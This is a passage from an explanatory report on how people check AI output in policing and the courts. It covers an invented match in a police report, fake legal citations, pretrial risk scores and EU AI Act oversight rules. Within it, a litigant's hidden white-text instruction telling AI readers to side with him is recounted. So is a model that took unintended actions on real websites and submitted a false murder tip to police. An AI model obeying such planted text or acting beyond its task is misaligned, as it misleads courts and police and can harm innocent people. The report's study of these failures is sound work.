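| 24 October | The Safety Advisory Group | Received it as evidence for reconsidering the ban |

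A specialist football officer had also searched Google for Maccabi's last UK match, but that didn't stop the error. The force's intelligence unit was the one check designed for this kind of material, but Cooke found that some of the information in the report had never gone through it, and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the match had no role in preparing the report.

After the first step, people heard about the match from a colleague. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) describes evidence that staff used Copilot without authorisation and did not initially tell senior officers. If the email had given a source for each claim, the silver commander would have seen that the claim about the match came from a chatbot and could have checked it in a minute.

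The invented match probably had little effect on the decision to ban Maccabi's supporters. The advisory group decided on the ban on 16 October, after oral briefings that didn't mention the match. The written report came a week later, when the group met again after strong public criticism. The IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales, says that report underpinned the ban, but given its date, it could have informed only the second meeting.

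Other AI material arrived earlier and may have mattered more. Before the ban, the gold commander sent the group a letter about violence around Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam. The committee found that some of the letter's questionable claims came from an AI search. Several claims about Amsterdam then appeared in the written report, and Cooke compared them with Dutch sources.

| What the force told the group | What Cooke found |
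|---|---|
| 5,000 Dutch officers had policed the match | Dutch commanders said 1,200, and the force's own records said about 2,000 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentioned one assault on one driver |
| Several officers suffered injuries | One officer had hearing loss |

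Not all these errors came from AI. Guildford told the committee that the figure of 5,000 was a "professional assumption". The force had official Dutch reports that contradicted several of the claims, and a line-by-line comparison would have revealed the discrepancies. All four errors exaggerated the disorder, and three made the fans or the confrontation look more dangerous. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment. Reviewers who already expect trouble from a group of fans are less likely to check a claim that fits that expectation.

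The advisory group's chair wrote to the force on 9 October to ask for a clearer rationale, and the gold commander replied with the inaccurate letter. The committee thought the group should have challenged the police more firmly, because the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. The group could have asked for the Dutch reports instead of a rationale, since people asked to justify a claim often respond with more claims.

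Guildford twice told the committee that AI had not been the source of the match. On 6 January 2026 he said that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. He learned about Copilot three days later. The committee accepted that he had not intended to mislead it but criticised his lack of "professional curiosity", because he had already been asked about AI in December.

In August 2026 the IOPC announced it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford and another senior officer allegedly failed to make sure the written report was accurate. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

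The police inspectorate has since recommended that chief constables set up quality checks for any intelligence document or risk assessment that staff prepare with AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). It also wants members of safety advisory groups to declare their use of AI and always have a person verify the results. West Midlands Police have barred AI from similar intelligence work.

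Concern about police use of AI has spread beyond intelligence reports. In October 2026, forces in England and Wales were told to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing statements for court (Thorne, *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, 2026). The same month, TechSpot reported that the IOPC was investigating a senior Derbyshire detective for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases (*UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot*, 2026).

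### Checking a legal citation

Lawyers and judges can check AI drafts more easily than the police can, because most of what they cite is in searchable databases. A clerk or a computer program can do some of the checking without understanding the case, but other parts need a lawyer's judgment.

| Question about a cited case | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | A database search |
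| Are the court, date and parties right? | A comparison with the database entry |
| Do the quoted words appear in the judgment? | A text search |
| Does the judgment support the point? | Reading it, including the facts and any exceptions |
| Is it still good law? | A search for later cases, then a judgment about whether they affect this point |
| Does the draft leave out a case that points the other way? | Fresh research |

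Similarly, software can check a number plate or an address in a police report against official records, but a person has to decide whether "became aggressive" fairly describes a man who raised his voice.

People often skip the first three checks, even though they take so little effort that there is little excuse for doing so. Cheong and colleagues cite a tracker that had recorded 1,345 incidents of invented citations by April 2026, involving 803 people without lawyers, 509 attorneys and 16 judges. The tracker includes only incidents that courts identified. Misleading accounts of real cases are much harder to prove than invented cases, so they could be far more common.

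Better research tools may make it even more important for reviewers to read the judgments cited. *Future for AI, Machine Learning and Assistive Technology in the Justice System* (Buckland, 2025) describes legal tools that retrieve real documents and base their answers on them. In tests, early versions of two such tools gave incorrect information 17% to 34% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4, an older general model. Current tools may do much better. But if a tool cites only real cases, searching for a case will reveal no errors, and a reviewer can find those that remain only by reading the judgment.

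### Text from unknown or misleading sources

Sometimes the reviewer also has to check who wrote a document. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back* describes *Arbuckle v Tanner*, a case in which AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript and found 39 discrepancies. They then contacted the transcriber, who had not produced or certified the documents. Reading the transcripts closely would probably not have revealed this, because they looked official.

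In another case that Hopkins describes, a man representing himself in Connecticut hid white text on the white background of his court filings, instructing any AI system that read them to agree with him. The trick failed because the court wasn't using AI to decide the matter. If a clerk had asked a chatbot for a summary, a judge could have compared it with the printed filing and still not known why the summary favoured one side.

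Police can also receive AI-written text from outside. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Fortune reported that the tip was marked as spam, so it apparently did not lead detectives to pursue an innocent person. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

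A spam label doesn't show that anyone recognised the tip as false. A more convincing tip might have reached a detective, who would have had no footage or first draft to compare it with. The detective could still ask the sender how they knew, and look for a detail that only a witness could have known and the police could confirm. Several tips with the same story would add little evidence, because one AI system could have written all of them.

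### Court orders that judges withdrew or lost on appeal

Two US federal judges withdrew orders in July 2025 after lawyers found serious errors in them. Both judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October.

| | Judge Julien Neals, New Jersey | Judge Henry Wingate, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Type of case | A securities lawsuit | A challenge to a state law on diversity programmes in schools |
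| Errors | Invented quotations and misstated case outcomes | People who weren't parties to the case, and words that weren't in the state law |
| Who used AI | A law school intern used ChatGPT for research | A law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with a draft |
| Review that failed | The draft went out before the usual review | Staff filed an early draft before the usual reviews and citation checks |
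| What the judge changed | Put a ban on generative AI in writing, where staff had previously heard it only orally | A second clerk now reviews every draft, with printed copies of all cited cases attached |

Both judges had a review process that might have caught the errors, but the orders became public without going through it. Adding another review at the end would not have helped if staff could still file a draft before it. A court could set its filing system to reject any order without a recorded approval of that exact version.

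Hopkins describes a similar failure by a Florida lawyer in *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*. The lawyer told an appeal court that he had found and removed invented cases from an AI draft, but the uncorrected draft reached the court. As with the cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School, somebody had found the error, but the correction didn't reach the people who needed it.

A Georgia trial court refused to reopen a divorce case in an order that relied on two cases that didn't exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. When the wife appealed, the lawyer's brief defended it with more invented cases. The order stood until June 2025, when the Georgia Court of Appeals threw it out in *Shahid v. Esaam*, sent the case back to the trial court and fined the lawyer $2,500. The appeal judges suspected generative AI but did not establish how the invented cases got into the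 documents.

Judges in many US courts ask the winning side to draft the order, which saves time but makes the judge's check more important. The lawyer drafting it has an interest in the result, and the judge may assume that the other side would have objected to a bad citation. In Georgia it took an appeal to correct the mistake, so the order would have stood if the losing side had been unable to afford one.

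### Guidance for judges

England and Wales first issued guidance on AI for judges in December 2023. Its main advice on verification, as Buckland summarises it, is that judges should always check the accuracy of information from AI tools, remind lawyers of their duty to verify AI research, and ask people without lawyers whether they have checked theirs. According to the guidance, AI is more useful for summarising text than for legal research, and chatbots may lean towards US law. A revised version from October 2025 keeps the duty to check AI information before relying on it and makes judges personally responsible for anything produced in their name.

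In July 2025, the US federal courts issued interim guidance that judges and staff should review and independently verify all AI-generated content. The courts also cautioned them against handing core judicial tasks, such as deciding cases, to AI. Cheong and colleagues count more than 100 orders by individual judges that ban AI-generated filings or require lawyers to disclose AI use, among other measures. One public defender they interviewed called the disclosure rules "vague and unenforceable" because nobody can agree on whether generative AI includes tools like automatic spelling correction.

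The American Bar Association tells lawyers to verify all AI outputs. Cheong and colleagues think a blanket rule of manual verification is too simple. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for questions to put to a witness can judge the suggestions by reading them, since a poor question does no harm if nobody asks it. But a citation or a statement of fact needs a source, because the court will rely on it.

Both countries' guidance leaves judges to work out how to verify a text. Wingate's rule about printed cases is more practical. A clerk who can't find a case to print learns that it may not exist, and the second clerk can read the printed judgment to check whether it supports the point. Omissions need a separate check, and the opposing lawyers are often best placed to do it because they have a reason to look for cases the draft leaves out.

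## Risk scores: when judges and officers depart from the recommendation

Judges can't check a risk score the way they can check a citation, because the score is a forecast of whether a defendant will come back for trial. In two closely studied US courts, judges went against the recommendation in roughly a fifth and a quarter of cases, respectively. These departures, or overrides, may mean that the human check is working, or that judges are replacing a fair estimate with a worse one.

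### How a score becomes a recommendation

Developers of a risk score start with records of past defendants and identify the facts most common among those who later missed court or faced a new arrest. They then use a statistical method called logistic regression to give each fact a weight. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges' decisions, report that the PSA's developers seem to have rounded its weights to whole numbers to make scoring easier. COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker publishes little about it, appears to add up weighted facts in much the same way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one system that uses modern machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

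*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes the tool used in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city. A defendant can collect up to 73 points for the risk of missing court and up to 30 for the risk of a new arrest, and the judge sees each total simplified to a score from 1 to 6. The tool recommends detention for defendants who score 6 for new arrests and release for everyone else, sometimes with regular check-ins. Two defendants whose new-arrest totals differ by one point can therefore get opposite recommendations although their estimated risks are almost the same. The cutoff is a policy decision, like the threshold for a face search.

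One common measure of a risk tool's accuracy is how often it gives a higher score to a defendant who later got into trouble than to one who didn't. Tossing a coin would achieve 50%. In the research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, achieved between 64% and 73%. That is useful, but it leaves many errors for a judge to correct, if the judge can tell which scores are wrong.

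### What a judge can check

The easiest check is to compare the inputs with court records, but those records can be wrong too. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, found bail forms in Harris County, Texas, that had two incompatible orders ticked, and criminal histories that left out charges from other counties.

It is harder to check whether the score suits this kind of defendant. A tool that scores women the same way as men can overstate women's risk, and three of 11 studies in one review found that pretrial tools predicted less well for defendants of colour. A judge can't test this in a courtroom, but can ask whether anyone has tested the tool on local people like the defendant. Many judges may not know enough about their tool to ask. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia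 judges were "very familiar" with the tool they used.

Finally, the judge can look for relevant facts that the score leaves out. In the mid-Atlantic city, the report to the judge describes the charges and where the defendant lives, neither of which the tool fully takes into account. In about 10% of cases, a pretrial officer has also noted an aggravating factor, usually a perceived threat to the community. Judges can add the most by using facts the score leaves out, but they can also give weight to facts that predict nothing. They can also count a fact twice, for example by setting bail because of earlier missed hearings that have already raised the score.

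### Why nobody can mark a single override

A detained defendant has no chance to miss court, and a released defendant who comes back doesn't prove that a high score was wrong. If 40% of people with the top score would miss court if released, 60% of releases in that group will look like successful overrides, even if the judge chose whom to release at random.

Looking at many cases doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the people whom judges release differ from the people they detain. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose the tool recommends detention for 100 defendants, and a judge releases 60 of them, of whom 12 miss court. If the other 40 were like the 60, 8 of them would have missed court if released. But the judge may have detained them because they seemed ready to leave town, and then the number could be 30. Based on the records alone, it could be anything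 from 0 to 40, so the rate for the whole group, had everyone been released, could be anything from 12% to 52%.

Angelova and colleagues applied this kind of best-case and worst-case calculation to real bail decisions and could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

Judges get lopsided feedback for the same reason. They find out when someone they released commits a crime, but not when someone they detained would have stayed out of trouble. A judge who learns only from experience may therefore become too strict.

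Even the recorded outcomes are imperfect. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that data on new arrests reflect racial disparities in the justice system as well as differences in actual risk. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, the same behaviour leads to more arrests there, so a high score for someone who lives there will more often appear correct. Missed court dates are a more reliable measure because they depend less on policing.

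Judges sometimes override a recommendation for reasons other than risk. When sentencing, they also have to consider how much punishment the crime deserves, so a judge may agree that someone is likely to reoffend but still think prison too harsh.

### Experiments with known outcomes

Researchers can avoid the missing outcomes by using old cases in which the court released the defendant and the outcome is on record. They give people a short description of each defendant, ask for a prediction, and compare the prediction with what happened.

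Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe two experiments on how people respond to a score. In one, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. In the other, Green and Chen found that lay participants who saw the score predicted better than those who didn't, but significantly worse than the score alone. The advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, though it affected the two groups differently when defendants were high-risk.

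As in the face-matching experiments, people improved with good software but overruled too many of its correct answers. But participants in the risk-score experiments had little information that the algorithm lacked. They had no hearing, no police report and no defence lawyer telling them about a defendant's new job. The experiments are therefore much better at detecting the noise that people add than any knowledge a judge might add.

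### Kentucky and Virginia

When Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory for bail decisions, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, according to research by the law professor Megan Stevenson reported in The Intercept (2020). Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways," and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of that increase had disappeared.

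This before-and-after comparison shows that a score can lose its influence without anyone changing the rules. It can't show whether judges were wrong to start overriding scores again. They may have learned that some low scores were misleading, or gone back to old habits.

Virginia judges began using a risk score in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. The state wanted to divert low-risk offenders from jail and prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants just below the cutoff, who were recommended for diversion, with those just above it. People so close to the cutoff are nearly alike, so any jump in sentences there is probably due to the recommendation. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

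The score influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people it recommended for diversion. To estimate the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. They found that nonviolent offenders were as likely to be in jail or prison as before, and found no robust evidence that these offenders reoffended less. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

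Many of the overrides involved young defendants. They had higher scores because young people reoffend more often, but judges often sentenced them leniently anyway. The table shows how much the score widened the sentencing gap between young and older defendants, and how much it would have widened the gap if judges had always followed it.

| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always complied |
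|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | 4 percentage points higher | 15 percentage points higher |
| Sentence length | 12% longer | 53% longer |

These overrides should not be counted as failures to catch a bad prediction or accept a good one. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. Judges were also more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores, which is harder to justify. Statewide, the score had no clear effect on racial disparities, but disparities grew in the courts where the score appeared to influence judges most.

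In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, incarceration would have fallen but young people would have received longer sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that reoffending would have risen slightly. The simulation behind that estimate assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. The earlier example used the same assumption to arrive at 8 missed court dates. If judges were good at spotting dangerous people, reoffending would have risen more than the simulation estimated.

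### When a score gives the judge cover

A judge may follow a recommendation without believing the prediction. Albright, a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to the judge, who could point to it if the defendant committed a crime.

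Virginia's separate risk score for sex offenders could only raise the upper end of the recommended sentence, yet sentences for that group fell overall after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score let judges be more lenient by protecting them from political attack.

Judges can also use a score to justify a harsher decision. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, describes judges who cited scores selectively at pretrial hearings to justify punitive conditions. In these courts, a decision that matches the score doesn't show that the judge checked the score, or even that the score influenced the decision.

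### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured that influence directly. Researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge would see the PSA's scores and a recommendation based on them. The recommendation was either cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to be released, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial the first randomised field trial of how risk assessments affect judges' decisions.

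In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases. They also had the recommendations that the judge never saw, so they could count how often the judge's decision differed from the recommendation even when the judge hadn't seen it.

| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Recommendation was cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
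| Recommendation was a signature bond, judge set cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All disagreements | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judge agreed with 69.9% of the recommendations without seeing them and 75.5% when they were visible, so the score raised agreement by only about 6 cases in every 100. The 75.5% alone could look like heavy reliance on the score. An agency that knows only how often its reviewers agree with a tool can't tell how much they depend on it.

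Randomisation also helps with the missing outcomes. If chance divides 2,000 defendants into two groups of 1,000, each group should contain about the same number of people who would return to court without bail, although nobody knows that number. If the judge gives signature bonds to 600 such people in one group and 630 in the other, the unknown number cancels out when the groups are compared, so the second group must contain about 30 fewer needless bail orders.

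By this method, showing the judge the recommendation made no significant difference to accuracy for missed court dates, new arrests or new arrests for violence. In cases where the recommendation was cash bail, the researchers found no clear sign that seeing it made the judge better at choosing which recommendations to reject. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues, also found little overall effect, but it found tentative evidence that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

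The trial had no group in which the recommendation automatically took effect, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could estimate only a range for how well it would have performed alone. Even so, it was clearly harsher than the judge, calling for cash bail in 36% of all cases while the judge set it in about 25%. Following it every time would have produced substantially more needless bail orders, particularly for defendants who weren't white. Llama 3, an old language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

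Whether the judge or the recommendation did better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the data favoured the judge if a needless bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as failing to set bail for someone who then misses court. For violent crime, the data favoured the judge even if a needless bail order is only about a third as bad as the opposite mistake. Only 5% of cases led to a new arrest for violence, so a harsh rule produces many needless bail orders for each violent crime it might prevent. Below these ratios the results were unclear, and the data never clearly favoured the recommendation.

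These are interim results from one county, covering about 40% of the trial's cases. Cash bail also doesn't always lead to detention, since some people pay it.

### Whose overrides improve on the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied differences between judges. Their data from the mid-Atlantic city cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Defendants stayed in jail in 12% of the cases where the algorithm recommended release and got out in 54% of those where it recommended detention. The overall override rate was 18%.

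A lenient judge will see more missed court dates than a strict one, even if both are equally good at judging people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, starting with those who had the lowest risk scores. The algorithm would have released some defendants whom the judge detained, so the researchers needed to know how those defendants would have behaved if released.

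The researchers estimated this from other judges' decisions. Defendants arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges almost at random, and some judges release far more people than others. Among defendants below a certain score, one judge might release 80%, another 90% and another 97%. If misconduct among those released rises steadily with the release rate, the researchers can extend the trend to estimate what would happen if a judge released all of them.

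On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or about 24 more people for every 1,000 released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the recommendation about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used facts that weren't in the score. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to aggravating factors, which predicted more. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the better judges put more emphasis on mental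 health, substance abuse and money, and the weaker ones on demographic factors such as race. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The method depends on extending those lines correctly and on judges caring only about misconduct, as the law there requires. Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to be reluctant to jail young people at bail hearings too, which could make some deliberate leniency look like poor prediction. Angelova and colleagues found similar results within age groups, so leniency toward young people probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

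Some of the overrides may not reflect what the judge wanted. The researchers counted defendants as detained if they couldn't pay their bail, and as released if they could. If a judge set bail for two people with the same score and only one could pay, the judge may appear to have followed the recommendation for one and overridden it for the other. The results for individual judges are also too imprecise for a court to use in deciding whose overrides to trust.

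The Wisconsin judge did better than the recommendations, but most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm. The two studies looked at different tools in different places, and they also made different comparisons. In Wisconsin, the recommendations were much stricter than the judge, while in the mid-Atlantic study the algorithm had to release as many people as each judge did. A score can rank defendants by risk better than most judges do and still come with recommendations that are too harsh. Moving the line between bail and release would help a court with that problem more than asking judges to override more carefully.

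### Knowledge or noise

Defenders of frequent overrides say that judges have information that the score leaves out. The Texas study by Manchanda and colleagues gives this some support, although it didn't involve a risk score. They analysed 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates and built sets of simple rules to predict each magistrate's rulings. About 18% of the rulings didn't match the predictions of any good set of rules. They read the records for 100 of these and found an explanation for every one. Some were errors on the form, some involved charges in other counties, and some depended on details such as how violent an assault had been.

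The same study also supports the view that overrides add noise. In matched sets of similar cases, magistrates agreed with their own rulings 76% of the time but with each other's only about 55% of the time. Two of them disagreed in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger, so a young defendant's chance of release clearly depended on who was on duty. The 55% figure probably understates agreement in ordinary cases, because magistrates required cash bail in 82.5% of all cases, and two who did so at random would agree about 71% of the time.

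Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research from New York by Kleinberg and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to be too strict with low-risk people whose current charge was serious.

Both views can be right about the same override. A judge may have a real reason that isn't in the data, such as an out-of-state address, and still predict worse because of it. Finding a reason for each ruling, as in Texas, shows that the judge wasn't acting arbitrarily, but it doesn't show that the reason improved the prediction. On the evidence so far, most judges' overrides don't improve predictions, though only the mid-Atlantic study has measured this judge by judge. That is a good argument for asking judges to give a specific reason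 before they detain someone with a low score at bail, where prediction is supposed to be the only question. The argument is weaker at sentencing, where judges have other legitimate aims.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign in this research that judges rely too heavily on scores, and think it should ease fears of automation bias. That seems fair for the US courts in these studies, but police officers may not treat scores the same way.

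### Police risk tools

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported abuse by a partner will suffer further violence. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the software calculates a risk level, and that level guides how much protection she gets. The officer can raise the level. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish non-profit, reported that officers kept the calculated level in about 95% of cases.

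That could be automation bias, but the Wisconsin trial shows why the figure alone can't prove it. Officers might have chosen the same level in most cases without the software. They also supply the answers that produce the score, so it partly reflects their view of the case. An officer who thinks the woman is in more danger than the questionnaire suggests could answer a doubtful question differently, and the statistics would not show an override.

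Risk scores for partner violence are hard to check against outcomes because police act on them. If police protect a woman with a high score and nobody attacks her, the score may have been too high or the protection may have worked. If they give little protection to a woman with a low score and her partner attacks her, the error is obvious, but only after the attack. An officer's doubts therefore matter most when the score is low, and the officer can follow them up by asking about recent threats, weapons or a planned separation, which the form may not fully cover.

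In England, Durham's police used a tool called HART to help with bail decisions. For *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) asked 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to discuss 13 police uses of AI. All four groups that rated tools for predicting reoffending called them an unacceptable risk. They objected to the idea of scoring people this way, so a better human check would probably not have changed their minds. Three groups would allow tools that predict who will become a victim, with rigorous checks, but two would not. The organisers recruited mainly through a programme on racial disparities in policing, so the participants don't represent the police or the public as a whole.

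## What the law requires of the human check

Laws on police AI often require a human check, but few set a standard for how well it has to work. The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee certain systems while they are in use, and its data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. The UK and some US states have their own rules.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply to systems classed as high-risk. The Finnish government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle hallituksen esitykseksi eräiden tekoälyjärjestelmien valvonnasta annetun lain muuttamiseksi* (2026), a draft bill on biometric searches, lists the fields in which such systems arise, including biometrics, law enforcement, border control and the courts. A system in one of these fields can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because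 it only improves work that a person has already finished. This exemption might cover software that tidies up an officer's own report, but it doesn't cover systems that profile people.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the oversight rules, covers the design of these systems as well as their use. Suppliers must build in oversight measures, tell the agency which ones to adopt, or both. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

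Awareness may not help much. In Fysh and Bindemann's face-matching experiment, students who knew that some labels were wrong still caught only 48% of the wrong "same" labels. Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which a court might read as requiring results. But it doesn't set a share of errors that people must catch, or require anyone to measure how many they do.

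### Two people must verify a match

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people by comparing their biometric data with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The agency may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it, so either of them can stop it.

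The article doesn't define "separately". The word seems to rule out one person comparing the faces while a colleague simply signs, but it doesn't clearly require a blind check. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, suggests a looser reading. According to the recital, the two people may belong to the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and the rule shouldn't cause unnecessary burden or delay. A second analyst who can see the first one's conclusion would therefore probably satisfy the rule, though an agency can still choose to make the second check blind.

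The article also does not specify how to verify a match. Two analysts could both compare the faces, or one could do so while an investigator finds out where the person was at the time of the crime. Both arrangements appear to comply, but the second should catch more errors, because a look-alike who fools one analyst is likely to fool the other.

If walking up to someone after a live alert and asking their name counts as acting on the match, two people have to verify the match first, and they can do little more than compare the faces. Talking to the person, which caught most of the false alerts in London, would come too late to count as one of the two verifications.

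Article 12 of the Act requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified each match. An entry shows that someone used each verifier's account to confirm the match, and a court can question both verifiers, but the entry doesn't show that either of them examined the faces. In the Mayfield case, the FBI could point to three of its own people who had agreed, although one of them hadn't done a full examination. The log would be much better evidence if it also included each verifier's reasons, saved before either could see the other's.

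### The exception for police and border control

The two-person rule doesn't apply to systems used in policing, border control, migration or asylum if EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate there. The exception has to come from the law, so a police chief can't set the rule aside for convenience. But a parliament could remove the rule for the uses in which a wrong match is most likely to lead to an arrest.

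There is a reasonable case for an exception in emergencies. If police are looking for a kidnapped child in a crowd, waiting for a second trained person could mean losing sight of the kidnapper. The case is much weaker for searches of recorded images, where a few minutes rarely matter. UK forces, which the Act doesn't cover, run about 25,000 searches a month against their national database. A second ten-minute comparison for every search would take about 4,200 hours a month, or roughly 26 full-time staff nationwide. The actual total would be lower, because only matches that police want to act on need a second person.

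### When the duty applies

The two-person rule isn't in force yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed it. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms that the new date for this class of systems is 2 December 2027. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14.

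A police force that starts using a system before December 2027 has longer to comply, until August 2030, as long as nobody significantly changes the system's design. This gives forces a reason to buy early. Older systems within the EU's large shared databases have until the end of 2030, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on most live identification by police, with limits on the permitted uses |
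| 2 December 2027 | Article 14, for new or significantly changed systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Article 14, for older systems that public authorities use |
| 31 December 2030 | The Act, for older systems in the EU's large shared databases |

Live identification is a special case because the rules in the first row already require some human checking. Where a country allows police to use it, they may not make a decision with adverse legal effects, such as an arrest, based solely on the system's output. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission's guidelines link this rule to Article 14, so that two people must verify a live match before police act on it. Even if Article 14 doesn't apply yet, a force would need at least one real human check before an arrest.

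### Whether states have used the exception

Neither of Sweden's two main texts on the subject uses the exception. The Swedish government's *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2025) contains a draft law on live facial recognition, and none of its 18 sections sets aside the two-person rule. The bill put to the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, had a planned start date of 1 July 2026, and parliament approved it in May, as Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* reported. The government's *Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering i efterhand* (2025) proposes a law on searches of recorded material, to take effect in January 2027, and that law doesn't set aside the rule either. The AI Act applies directly in every member state, so the two-person rule will bind Swedish police unless another law removes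 it.

It isn't clear whether any other member state has used the exception. *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025) lists 16 member states, including Sweden, whose police already search for faces in recorded images. The others have until December 2027 to decide.

The Swedish texts focus on a different safeguard, permission to search. Under the draft law on live recognition, a court or prosecutor must approve the use of the system and specify the person sought, the area and the period, which can't exceed a month. In urgent cases, police can start first and apply within 24 hours. Approval limits surveillance but can't catch a false positive, because the court or prosecutor decides before the cameras have matched anyone.

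Police will also not need permission for many searches of recorded images. The AI Act requires it when they are searching for a particular suspect or convicted person, but not when they are first trying to identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. According to the Finnish government, comparing a face from a surveillance camera with police databases is an initial identification of this kind. Robert Williams and Angela Lipps were arrested after searches for an unknown suspect. In Europe, similar searches would probably need no permission, so the checks on the match would have to protect the people it identifies. The Act will also forbid basing decisions with adverse legal effects solely on such a match, but the Commission has yet to publish its guidance on these searches.

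### Decisions based solely on automated processing

The EU also protects people affected by automated decisions. With some exceptions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which covers the police, requires member states to prohibit such decisions when they have adverse legal effects or significantly affect someone, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards. These must include at least the right to have a person intervene.

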